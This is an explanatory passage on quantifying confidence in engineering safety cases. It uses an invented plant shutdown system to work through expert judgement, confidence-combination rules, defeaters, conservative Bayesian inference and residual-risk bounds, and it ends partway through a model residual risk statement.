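The shutdown system's safety case depends on the engineers' judgement that the simulated demands are realistic. Suppose an independent assessor puts the probability of this at 95 percent. The figure means little until the assessor defines "realistic". One checkable definition is that no kind of demand is more than 10 percent more common at the plant than in the tests, and that the simulator recognises every failed shutdown. If both conditions hold, the software's upper limit rises from 0.0003 to at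 most 0.00033, which is still within the 0.00034 available after allowing for the hardware.

The assessor can start with similar cases, following a procedure by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Strigini recommends it because people tend to rely too much on details of the case in front of them. Suppose the supplier has built 23 earlier simulators, and plant records later showed that 19 of them were realistic in this sense. The starting figure is then 83 percent.

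The assessor then compares the new simulator with the plant's own records, which contain 36 real demands, and finds no important difference. In the assessor's judgement, a realistic simulator would pass this comparison 8 times in 10 and an unrealistic one 2 times in 10. Of 230 simulators with the supplier's record, 190 would be realistic, and 152 of those would pass. Of the 40 unrealistic ones, 8 would also pass. So 152 of the 160 that pass, or 95 percent, would be realistic.

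If an unrealistic simulator would pass 4 times in 10 instead of 2, the result would fall to about 90 percent. A reader can only see this if the assessor writes down the steps. Nair and colleagues separate the trustworthiness of evidence, which depends on the process, people and tools behind it, from its appropriateness for the claim. Using their list and the known weaknesses of expert judgement, the assessor should record:

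- The exact claim, the version of the simulator and the date of the judgement.
- The assessor's relevant experience, any connection with the developer, and how earlier estimates of this kind turned out.
- The similar cases, including how the assessor chose them and why they are comparable.
- How the developer generated the demands and checked that the simulator detects known failures.
- The strongest reasons for doubt. For example, a kind of demand that makes up 2 percent of the total has a 48 percent chance of being absent from 36 records.
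- The separate estimates of any other assessors, with their reasons. If one said 70 percent, the record should not show only an average or a final consensus.
- What would change the figure, such as a real demand of a kind that the tests left out.

The record should also keep this 95 percent apart from the 95 percent confidence in the test result, since combining them is a separate step. The experts' judgement is partly about demands that haven't happened yet, so the assessor should be slow to raise their figure much further. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that very high confidence is especially hard to reach in claims about uncertain future outcomes. Another hundred real demands that match the simulator would be a better reason to raise the figure than a second meeting of the same experts.

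## Combine the parts into confidence in the claim

The assessor of the shutdown system must now weigh a test result, a judgement that the simulator is realistic, a static analysis and a record of development to SIL 3. The plant's managers need to know how confident they can be that the top claim is true. Arithmetic can help, but an assessor who starts with it may multiply together figures for doubts that nobody has investigated.

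### Two linked arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing two separate arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Separating them avoids the long, rambling cases that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also criticises.

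The two arguments meet at "assurance claim points", which are marks on the links in the safety argument's diagram. Each link contains an assertion that could be wrong:

| Link | What the author asserts | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The evidence is trustworthy and suits the claim | The simulator records every failed shutdown |
| Context | The background information is right for this system | The list of kinds of demand fits this plant |
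| Inference | The lower claims are enough to support the one above | If the hardware and the software each stay within their limits, so does the whole system |

The SIL 3 record belongs in the confidence argument because it describes how the team worked, not how the system behaves when the pressure rises.

At each claim point, the author gives grounds for the assertion, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge and explains why they are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because contrary evidence probably doesn't exist, or because the rest of the argument would survive it. In an insulin pump example, the word processor might have corrupted the design document. Nobody has reported such an error, and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal the error anyway. If a gap is too serious, the developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, or look for more evidence.

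A large safety case has too many links to treat them all this way, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with those that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same gap. For instance, the shutdown system's tests and static analysis might both rely on the same written requirements, so both could miss a mistake in them. Hawkins and colleagues have only preliminary experience to support the approach. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends it to arguments about the system in operation.

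### Answer the defeaters first

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Engineers raise these objections whenever they write a safety case, but often leave no record of them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced a stricter method for building safety cases, proposed recording these objections and their answers in the case and using them to assess confidence.

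*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a sound argument before anyone calculates a probability. Each claim must follow from its sideclaim and the claims below it, and the evidence must be strong. For example, "every listed hazard is under control" supports "the system is safe" only with the sideclaim that the list is complete and covers combinations of hazards. Assessors must then address every defeater.

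Suppose a reviewer objects that the simulator might record a shutdown even when the valve has stuck. Until somebody investigates, the claim based on the tests counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. These claims don't count as false, because the software may work perfectly even if this evidence is worthless. The engineers could simulate 50 stuck valves. If the simulator reports all 50 as failures, the engineers have refuted the defeater, and they keep the record for later readers. If it misses any, they have to repair the simulator and repeat the tests.

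Assessors can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if the risk it poses is small enough. For example, a static analysis tool may leave warnings that it can't settle and that people then have to review. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred might not. To decide, assessors consider how likely they are to have misjudged a doubt and the worst that could follow, so they already roughly judge risk at this stage.

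Some practical evidence supports looking for defeaters. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety cases. One had searched for defeaters for the first time in a company that already produced a safety case for each release. The search found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix.

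Other participants found it hard to know when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby propose continuing until the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and deciding whether a case has met it again requires judgement.

Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to summarise the work simply by counting resolved defeaters, for example "18 out of 20 resolved". This count treats a defeater about a spelling mistake the same as one about a missing hazard. Some of their interviewees also noted that safety case authors can reword ordinary claims as defeaters, which might make confidence look higher than it is.

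In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent, unambiguous, from a trusted source and produced by a sound method, or if they can control an assumption. In their example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real surface, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. These labels prevent a serious doubt from being hidden in an average, but they don't distinguish a claim with one small doubt from a claim with hardly any support.

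### Choose a rule that fits the argument

Confidence is an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus that probability. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a set of rules for working out confidence in a claim from confidence in the claims below it, and a revised version followed in March 2026. The right rule depends on how the lower claims support the upper one. The table applies each rule to three claims with confidences c of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and therefore doubts d of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2:

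| Rule | When it fits | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All the claims must be true, and they may be related in any way | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3), or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All must be true, and they are independent | c1 × c2 × c3 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | c1 × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
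| Weighted sum | Each claim covers a separate case | w1c1 + w2c2 + w3c3 | 0.865 |
| Maximum | Each supports the whole conclusion, but their evidence overlaps | The largest c | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | 0.997 |

The chain uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the weighted sum uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how good the evidence is.

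The claim that the software contributes at most 0.00034 to the shutdown system's pfd depends on both a good test result and a realistic simulator. An assessor who starts from a flat prior has about 95 percent confidence in this bound if the simulator is realistic, and 95 percent confidence that it is. Multiplying the two gives about 90 percent confidence in the claim. This calculation gives the tests no credit if the simulator is unrealistic, which is cautious but reasonable.

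Suppose the developer had planned and completed a clean run of 20,000 demands. Confidence in the result would rise to more than 99 percent, and the product to just under 95 percent. More simulated demands could hardly raise the product further, because the doubt about the simulator would remain.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby applied the product or the sum of doubts to every step. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the calculated confidence falls with each additional claim, whatever that claim contributes. For a case that rests on 100 claims, each held with 99 percent confidence, the product gives 37 percent and the sum of doubts gives zero. They had also noticed that deleting part of an argument raised the calculated confidence.

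#### Separate hazards

For an argument that covers several hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby weight each part by its share of the risk. In their example, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from another alone, and 10 percent from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three parts is 90, 95 and 80 percent:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

They then multiply this by 99 percent, their confidence that the three cases are separate and complete, and get 89.6 percent.

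A weighted sum is correct if exactly one of the cases will occur and the weights are their probabilities. But a plant may face all three during its life. The probability that it can deal with all of them is at most 80 percent, the figure for the weakest part, and could be as low as 65 percent. The 90.5 percent is closer to the probability that the system can deal with one hazard picked at random, with riskier hazards more likely to be picked. An author who writes "all hazards are under control" above a weighted sum therefore claims more than the calculation supports.

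### Add the static analysis

Suppose the longer test run supports the software claim with 95 percent confidence, and the assessor thinks the static analysis alone would support it with 90 percent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same two figures in an example about unreachable code.

If the static analysis adds nothing that the tests haven't already covered, the maximum rule leaves confidence at 95 percent. If the doubts about the two are independent, they multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5 percent. Independence matters more when the evidence is weak. With two lines of evidence at 49 percent each, assuming independence gives 74 percent confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 percent.

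The assessor is only 90 percent confident that the doubts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby put independence in a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it:

0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8955, or about 89.6 percent

This happens to be the same figure as in the hazard example, and it is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but here it has apparently reduced confidence in the claim. An assessor who ignored the static analysis would be more confident than one who used it, even though the analysis found nothing wrong.

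This happens because multiplying by 0.90 gives no credit for the other 10 percent, as if the software were sure to miss its target whenever the doubts were not independent. In that case the tests would still support the claim at 95 percent or more. Counting both cases gives

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905, or about 99.1 percent

The doubt falls from about 10.5 percent to just under 1 percent, although the evidence is the same. The calculation assumes that testing justifies 95 percent confidence whether or not the doubts are independent. If testing justified less in one case, it would have to justify more in the other, because 95 percent is the average of the two. The combined confidence therefore can't fall below 95 percent as long as the static analysis doesn't count against the claim in either case.

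Hafver and colleagues mention a rule between these two, which assumes even odds that the claim is true if its justification fails. For the shutdown system it gives 0.8955 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 94.6 percent, still slightly less than testing alone gives. They warn against using it because the numbers may look more precise than the knowledge behind them justifies.

The three results differ because the rules assume different things about what happens when the sideclaim is false:

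| If independence fails, confidence in the claim is | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 94.6 percent |
| 95 percent, from testing alone | 99.1 percent |

Before multiplying by a sideclaim, an assessor should therefore ask how much support would remain without it. If none would remain, as when engineers have measured test coverage only on the source code, multiplying is reasonable. For the shutdown system's software, 89.6 percent is a valid but useless minimum, because testing had already established a minimum of 95 percent.

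Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values of such probabilities "carry little significance" and that the probabilities were meant for comparing arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* repeats this caution. But even comparing arguments this way would mislead the shutdown system's developer, who might drop the static analysis to raise confidence from 89.6 to 95 percent. A simple check on any rule is to remove one piece of favourable evidence and see whether the result goes up.

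The choice of new evidence matters as well as the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After 20,000 clean demands, another thousand would be unsurprising even if the software had a rare fault. A clean result from static analysis would be more informative if the analysis usually detects faults of that kind.

### Show what the evidence has in common

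Doubts about different pieces of evidence are often only partly independent. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the software's written requirements omit an important kind of demand, and neither the tests nor the static analysis could reveal this. That 4 percent is already part of the 5 percent doubt about testing and the 10 percent doubt about the analysis. If the remaining doubts are independent, the combined doubt is just over 4 percent, so confidence is about 95.9 percent rather than the 99.5 percent that full independence would give. A second kind of analysis based on the same requirements would hardly help, but a process engineer who checked the requirements might.

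A Bayesian belief network can represent such connections. The analyst draws a node for each uncertainty, such as whether the requirements are right, and arrows from it to whatever it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading to it. Software then calculates how a new finding, such as a passed test, changes the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby built a small network for software testing. In it, an unreliable test oracle, which decides whether each test has passed, made it disappointingly likely that a faulty system would be accepted. Adding a check that the specification was testable made this less likely. They concede that the network's probabilities were "plucked from the air" and think it is mainly useful for exploring how its variables depend on one another.

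They recommend networks only for steps with complicated dependencies. An analyst can't generate a useful network automatically from a safety case's diagram, because the diagram shows which claims support others but not which doubts share a cause.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to subjective logic, lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose an analyst has a poor camera image of a traffic light and assigns 0.5 to red, 0.2 to yellow and 0.3 to "red or yellow". Belief in red is 0.5, but its plausibility is 0.8, because the uncommitted 0.3 might also belong to red. The gap between the two shows how much is still unknown. But the many competing rules for combining evidence from several sources can give different answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods may be suitable for judging single items of evidence, but not for the reasoning that connects them.

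### Three counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods. Five used belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. For the other three, they found no worked example they could reproduce or usefully adapt.

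**One weak claim among many.** In one example the argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them was very poor, scoring 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. Because the evidence about the other hazards was good, the sufficiency of the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. The method still rated the argument acceptable, which hid a problem that any engineer would want to investigate.

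**Merging or splitting claims can change the score.** Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the effect with a simpler case. The average of two claims at 95 and 50 percent is 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent.

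Another method gave 89.5 percent confidence that a system was safe when there was 85 percent confidence that its hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence in the list to 0.1 percent, the method still gave 86.4 percent confidence that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because assessors reject unsound arguments before calculating anything. Assessors would not accept a claim with very poor evidence, or a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete. This deals with the extreme cases, but milder ones can still cause problems.

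Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards of equal weight, with 99 percent confidence for 19 of them and 70 percent for the last. The weighted sum is 97.6 percent, although the chance that all 20 hazards are under control can't exceed 70 percent. The product of confidences is only 58 percent. A check for soundness might not catch the weak claim, because soundness is a yes-or-no judgement and some assessors might accept a claim at 70 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product of confidences and the sum of doubts as additional checks, since both are highly sensitive to a weak claim.

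Even when every claim passes a soundness check, splitting one can change the average. Two claims at 95 and 80 percent might both pass, with an average of 87.5 percent. Splitting the first into ten claims at 95 percent each raises the average to 93.6 percent. The remedy is to split its weight as well, so that each of the ten parts counts for a twentieth of the total and the average stays at 87.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence deserve less confidence. That is often true of a test campaign, but "excess pressure" at the plant could reasonably be one hazard or several, depending on whether the analysts separate a blocked outlet from a runaway reaction.

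The reply works best for the hazard list, mainly because confidence in the list is multiplied by confidence in the other claims. With 90 percent confidence in the other claims, Bloomfield and Rushby get 76.5 percent overall when confidence in the list is 85 percent, and 89.9 percent when it is 99.9 percent. If confidence in the list were 0.1 percent, their rule would give 0.09 percent. A figure this low means that the argument gives almost no support, not that the system is almost certainly dangerous, since a system can be safe even if its developers never listed every hazard.

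Calculations that avoid absurd results may still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway found empirical evidence for only two of the 12 methods. In one study, 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. When they repeated an assessment, their answers typically changed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and their answers differed from the method's by about as much. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a method would lead to more accurate assessments. Neither study compared the calculated confidence with how systems later performed.

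Graydon and Holloway propose three tests of a method for calculating confidence. Different people should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments about the same system should give similar results, and systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their newer rules with derivations and worked examples, but these can't replace such tests.

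### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had an average of 16 years' experience with safety cases and similar work, in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. All of them relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and only one had a clearly positive one. Some doubted that the results were trustworthy, or that a number could adequately represent a complicated argument. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86 percent confident the system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Others didn't know what to do with a result. If a team raises its confidence from 82 to 87 percent, the method doesn't provide a way to tell whether that is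 enough to start operating.

The amount of work is another obstacle. One Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. For a case with 300 bottom-level claims and 200 higher ones, somebody would have to choose and defend 1,800 numbers. One participant who had used a belief network, however, found that experts could usefully react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. Experts may find this easier than producing a figure from nothing, but the starting figure could anchor their judgement.

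These interviews show why people are reluctant to use quantitative methods, but they don't show that the methods fail. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Familiar methods have problems too. One participant thought the industry relied too much on peer review, and nine wondered how anyone could be confident in an assessment of confidence, whether or not it used numbers. Most still considered such assessments valuable, and 16 of the 19 wanted them to be recommended or mandatory.

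A confidence figure is probably most useful to a team that has already reviewed the argument and wants to know which doubt to work on next. The shutdown system's top claim is true if the hardware and the software both stay within their limits. Suppose the engineers are 90 percent confident about the hardware. If they are 99.1 percent confident about the software, the sum of doubts gives at least 89 percent confidence in the top claim. If they rely on testing alone, which gives 95 percent confidence about the software, their confidence in the top claim is at least 85 percent.

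Most of the remaining doubt is about the hardware, so better records of how often valves stick would help more than another analysis of the software. Either software figure leads to the same advice. If the advice changed with the choice of rule, the team would need to settle which rule fits before spending the money. The team should also name the rule beside each result in the safety case, so that readers can repeat the calculation with a different rule.

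### Confidence is not a level of risk

A confidence of 89 percent in the top claim does not mean that the system works on 89 percent of demands or that the residual risk is 11 percent.

To turn confidence in a claim into a level of risk, an assessor also has to estimate how badly the system would perform if the claim were false. Suppose the assessors at two plants are both 89 percent confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000. At one plant, the doubt is that the valves might stick slightly more often than expected from the records, which would raise the pfd to 1 in 800. At the other, the doubt is that the software might fail to respond to an entire kind of demand and miss 1 shutdown in 20. The operators at the second plant face a much greater risk, although the claim and the confidence are identical.

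## Turn doubt about the argument into a residual risk

In 2024 Bishop and colleagues proposed a formula that combines confidence in a claim with how badly the system might perform if the claim were false.

### The two-case formula

The assessor needs three numbers: qL, the claimed failure probability (for example, 1 in 1,000 demands); P, the assessor's confidence that the claim is true; and qH, the highest failure probability that is plausible if the claim is false.

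If the claim is true, the system fails on the next demand with a probability of at most qL. If it is false, that probability is at most qH. Weighting the two cases by how likely they are gives

risk ≤ P × qL + (1 − P) × qH

Bishop and colleagues apply this to a system with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion. The assessors are 99 percent confident in the claim, and they are sure that the true figure is no worse than one in a thousand:

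0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. If the developers claimed 1 in a trillion with the same confidence, the bound would hardly change, but cutting the doubt to 0.1 percent would reduce it tenfold. The system may be as good as they claim, because the bound is only the highest risk that someone with these beliefs should expect on the next demand.

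### The shutdown system's figure

For the shutdown system, qL is 0.001. Suppose the engineers think the worst plausible mistake is that the software ignores one entire kind of demand, and that the largest kind the tests could have missed makes up a tenth of all demands. Then qH is 0.1. Suppose also, for now, that the hardware is certain to stay within its limit, so confidence in the top claim equals confidence in the software. That was 89.6 percent under one rule for combining the tests with the static analysis, and 99.1 percent under another:

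0.896 × 0.001 + 0.104 × 0.1 = 0.0113, or about 11 failures per 1,000 demands

0.991 × 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019, or about 2 failures per 1,000 demands

There are four demands a year, and a missed shutdown has a 1 in 10 chance of killing the operator. The operator's yearly risk of death is therefore at most about 1 in 220 with the lower confidence and 1 in 1,300 with the higher. HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, so whether the plant appears to meet it depends on the choice of rule. Neither figure meets the owner's limit of 1 in 2,500, because the owner derived the top claim from exactly that limit and left no room for doubt about the claim.

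The answer depends heavily on qH. The table gives the bound in failures per 1,000 demands:

| Worst plausible pfd (qH) | 89.6 percent confidence | 99.1 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 105 | 10 |

By comparison, making the top claim ten times stricter would lower the 11.3 only to 10.5. At that level of confidence, the engineers would do better to find out how badly the software could fail than to run more tests to support a lower qL.

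The hardware is not really certain to stay within its limit, and the engineers are only 90 percent confident that it will. Adding this 10 percent doubt to the 0.9 percent about the software, and keeping qH at 0.1, gives about 12 failures per 1,000 demands. But this treats valves that stick too often as if they were as dangerous as software that ignores a tenth of all demands. Suppose the valve records make a hardware pfd above 0.005 implausible. The assessor can then apply the formula to each part, using the limits of 0.00066 for the hardware and 0.00034 for the software:

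Hardware: 0.9 × 0.00066 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0011

Software: 0.991 × 0.00034 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0012

The total is 0.0023, or about 1 failure in 430 demands. This sum is valid even if the doubts are related, because expected values add either way.

### Learning from operation

A system that failed on 1 demand in 10 would have only a 12 percent chance of handling 20 in a row, so each success makes the worst case less believable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed how to use such evidence without a complete prior, which experts find very hard to supply (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

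Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a belief the assessor can defend, such as 80 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that produces the worst result given the operating record. Before operation, the worst prior puts all the confidence at qL and all the doubt at qH, or at 1 if the assessor can't defend anything lower. This gives the two-case formula.

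Keeping that prior once operation begins would be a mistake. A system with a pfd of 1 can't handle even one demand, so a single success would remove the entire doubt. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that naive attempts to be conservative can lead to over-optimism. The method avoids this by moving the doubt to a new value, z, as the record grows. After n demands without a failure, the bound is

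[P(1 − qL)ⁿ × qL + (1 − P)(1 − z)ⁿ × z] / [P(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − P)(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is whatever value makes the result largest. For a long record and a small qL, this is roughly 1/n. A much worse system would probably have failed by now, and a much better one would add little risk.

In the 2024 example by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80 percent confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 1 in 100,000. If the remaining 20 percent doubt includes the possibility that the system fails every time, the initial bound on the pfd is about 1 in 5. About 1,000 accident-free demands bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and about 10,000 bring it to 2 in 100,000. Further accident-free demands bring it closer to the claimed 1 in 100,000, but never below. To get below that figure, the assessor must state a further belief, either some confidence in a stricter limit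 or some probability that the system has no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable stating a probability of no faults, for example when the system is very simple and formally verified.

At the invented plant, real demands come only four times a year. With an initial confidence of 99.1 percent and a qH of 0.1, the bound falls from 1.9 failures per 1,000 demands to 1.6 after one year without failures and 1.2 after five. With an initial confidence of 89.6 percent, it falls from 11.3 to 8.0 and then 3.0. The simulated demands can't be counted again because they are already part of the confidence figure.

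These calculations again assume that the demands are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* reports that even small departures from this assumption can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that more successes can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence if the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated. A long run of successes may then indicate that the tests are too alike.

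### Cautious deployment

If the risk is highest before there is any operating record, a company can limit the harm by starting small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast it can then expand. If an assessor is 92 percent confident that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, they can be 95 percent confident that there will be no mishap during five times as much operation as the company has already completed safely.

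A growing fleet uses up this allowance in less calendar time. If a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. The allowance covers five times the past operation, so it runs out when total operation reaches six times its current level. That happens when the time since production began is √6, or about 2.45, times what it is now, so the assessor can look ahead only about 1.45 times the period already completed.

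One of their examples is a fleet of vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the company then adds ten a month. The period the assessor can be confident about drops to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month in the first year of expansion, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a presentation on autonomous vehicles, argues that such schemes won't work as hoped, because testing without a safety driver is itself unsafe and gradual expansion doesn't fix that. The objection is strong for the first stage, because no operating record supports the 92 percent yet. That figure has to come from design, analysis and other tests, and people on the road bear the risk if it is wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves doubt that the method suits ordinary cars over their whole lifetime. At a plant,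 a second protection can limit the initial risk. A relief valve that fails independently of the shutdown system, and at most once in ten demands, would reduce the bound from 2.3 shutdown failures per 1,000 demands to 0.23 unprotected demands per 1,000.

The record also loses value when the system or its use changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new setting. The assessor starts with 80 percent confidence, which rises to 84.4 percent after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it only to about 89.9 percent, and more of them would add very little.

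A single failure can undo the confidence gained from years of good experience. Suppose we are 99.1 percent confident that the shutdown system's pfd is 0.001, and the only alternative is 0.1. If the system failed on its first real demand, our confidence in the lower figure would drop to about 52 percent.

### When the claimed risk is very small

Ord and colleagues had applied similar reasoning to catastrophes in 2008. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

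P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A). The formula resembles the two-case formula, but its P(X | not A) is an average that includes cases where the system is perfectly safe, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. In the two-case formula, qH applies only if the claim is false. An assessor who combines the doubt from one formula with the failure probability from the other may therefore get the wrong answer.

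Serious errors in arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, in which the estimated risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the stated risk.

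The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe its destruction. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their new estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They saw no good basis for assuming a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far greater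 than the estimate itself.

When the stated risk is almost zero, practically any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than stated than that it is lower. A better way to answer the doubt is to add an argument that doesn't depend on the original one. In its analysis, CERN argued that black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and that if both points were wrong, dense stars would already have been destroyed. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail.

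### Objections to the formula

The most obvious weakness is that qH is often a guess. Nobody has measured how badly an unknown mistake would affect the shutdown system, and the bound depends heavily on that effect. But leaving out the second term means assuming that the system would be no worse than claimed even if the claim were false, and experience gives little support for that. According to Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

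Engineers can often replace part of the guess with a backup claim, a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 percent of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, while the rest have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident probability of at most about 1 in 1,000 per flight. If the manufacturer were also 99 percent confident that a model that missed the main target would still achieve 1 in 10,000, that bound would fall to about 1 in 50,000. Strigini thinks this explains why regulators like to see evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

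An expected value also hides the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same software, with 4,000 demands a year between them. A bound of 1.9 failures per 1,000 demands means about eight missed shutdowns a year on average. That average combines a 99.1 percent chance of about four with a 0.9 percent chance of about 400. The average is enough to describe one operator's risk on the next demand, but an authority responsible for all the plants needs to see both cases. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues add that the worst prior for the next demand is generally not the worst for a longer period, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each measure.

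Regulators can allow for doubt by adding a margin, as they did at Sizewell B, but they need to calculate whether the margin is large enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tested this approach. An assessor who is 99 percent confident in a pfd of 1 in 100,000 might claim only 1 in 1,000. If the system might fail on every demand, the bound is about 1 in 100, so this hundredfold margin is too small. It becomes sufficient after four representative demands without a failure, so margins can work well alongside cautious operation.

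Another worry is that numbers can lead people to disregard good judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious concerns beforehand about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Strigini (2021) responds to the complaint that people shouldn't make up numbers by pointing out that some requirements, such as a limit on extra deaths per year, are unavoidably numerical. Both points are reasons to publish the figure together with the doubts it leaves out.

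### A model residual risk statement

Some doubts have no useful number. By the final assessment, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept only a manageable number of minor concerns, and negligible ones, whose risk stays acceptable even if they occur many times. For the shutdown system, the whole statement could look like this:

- Scope. This statement covers the installed version of the shutdown system at this plant, with about four demands a year.
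- Residual risk. We expect at most 2.3 failures per 1,000 demands. The operator's risk of death from excess pressure is at most about 1 in 1,100 a year.
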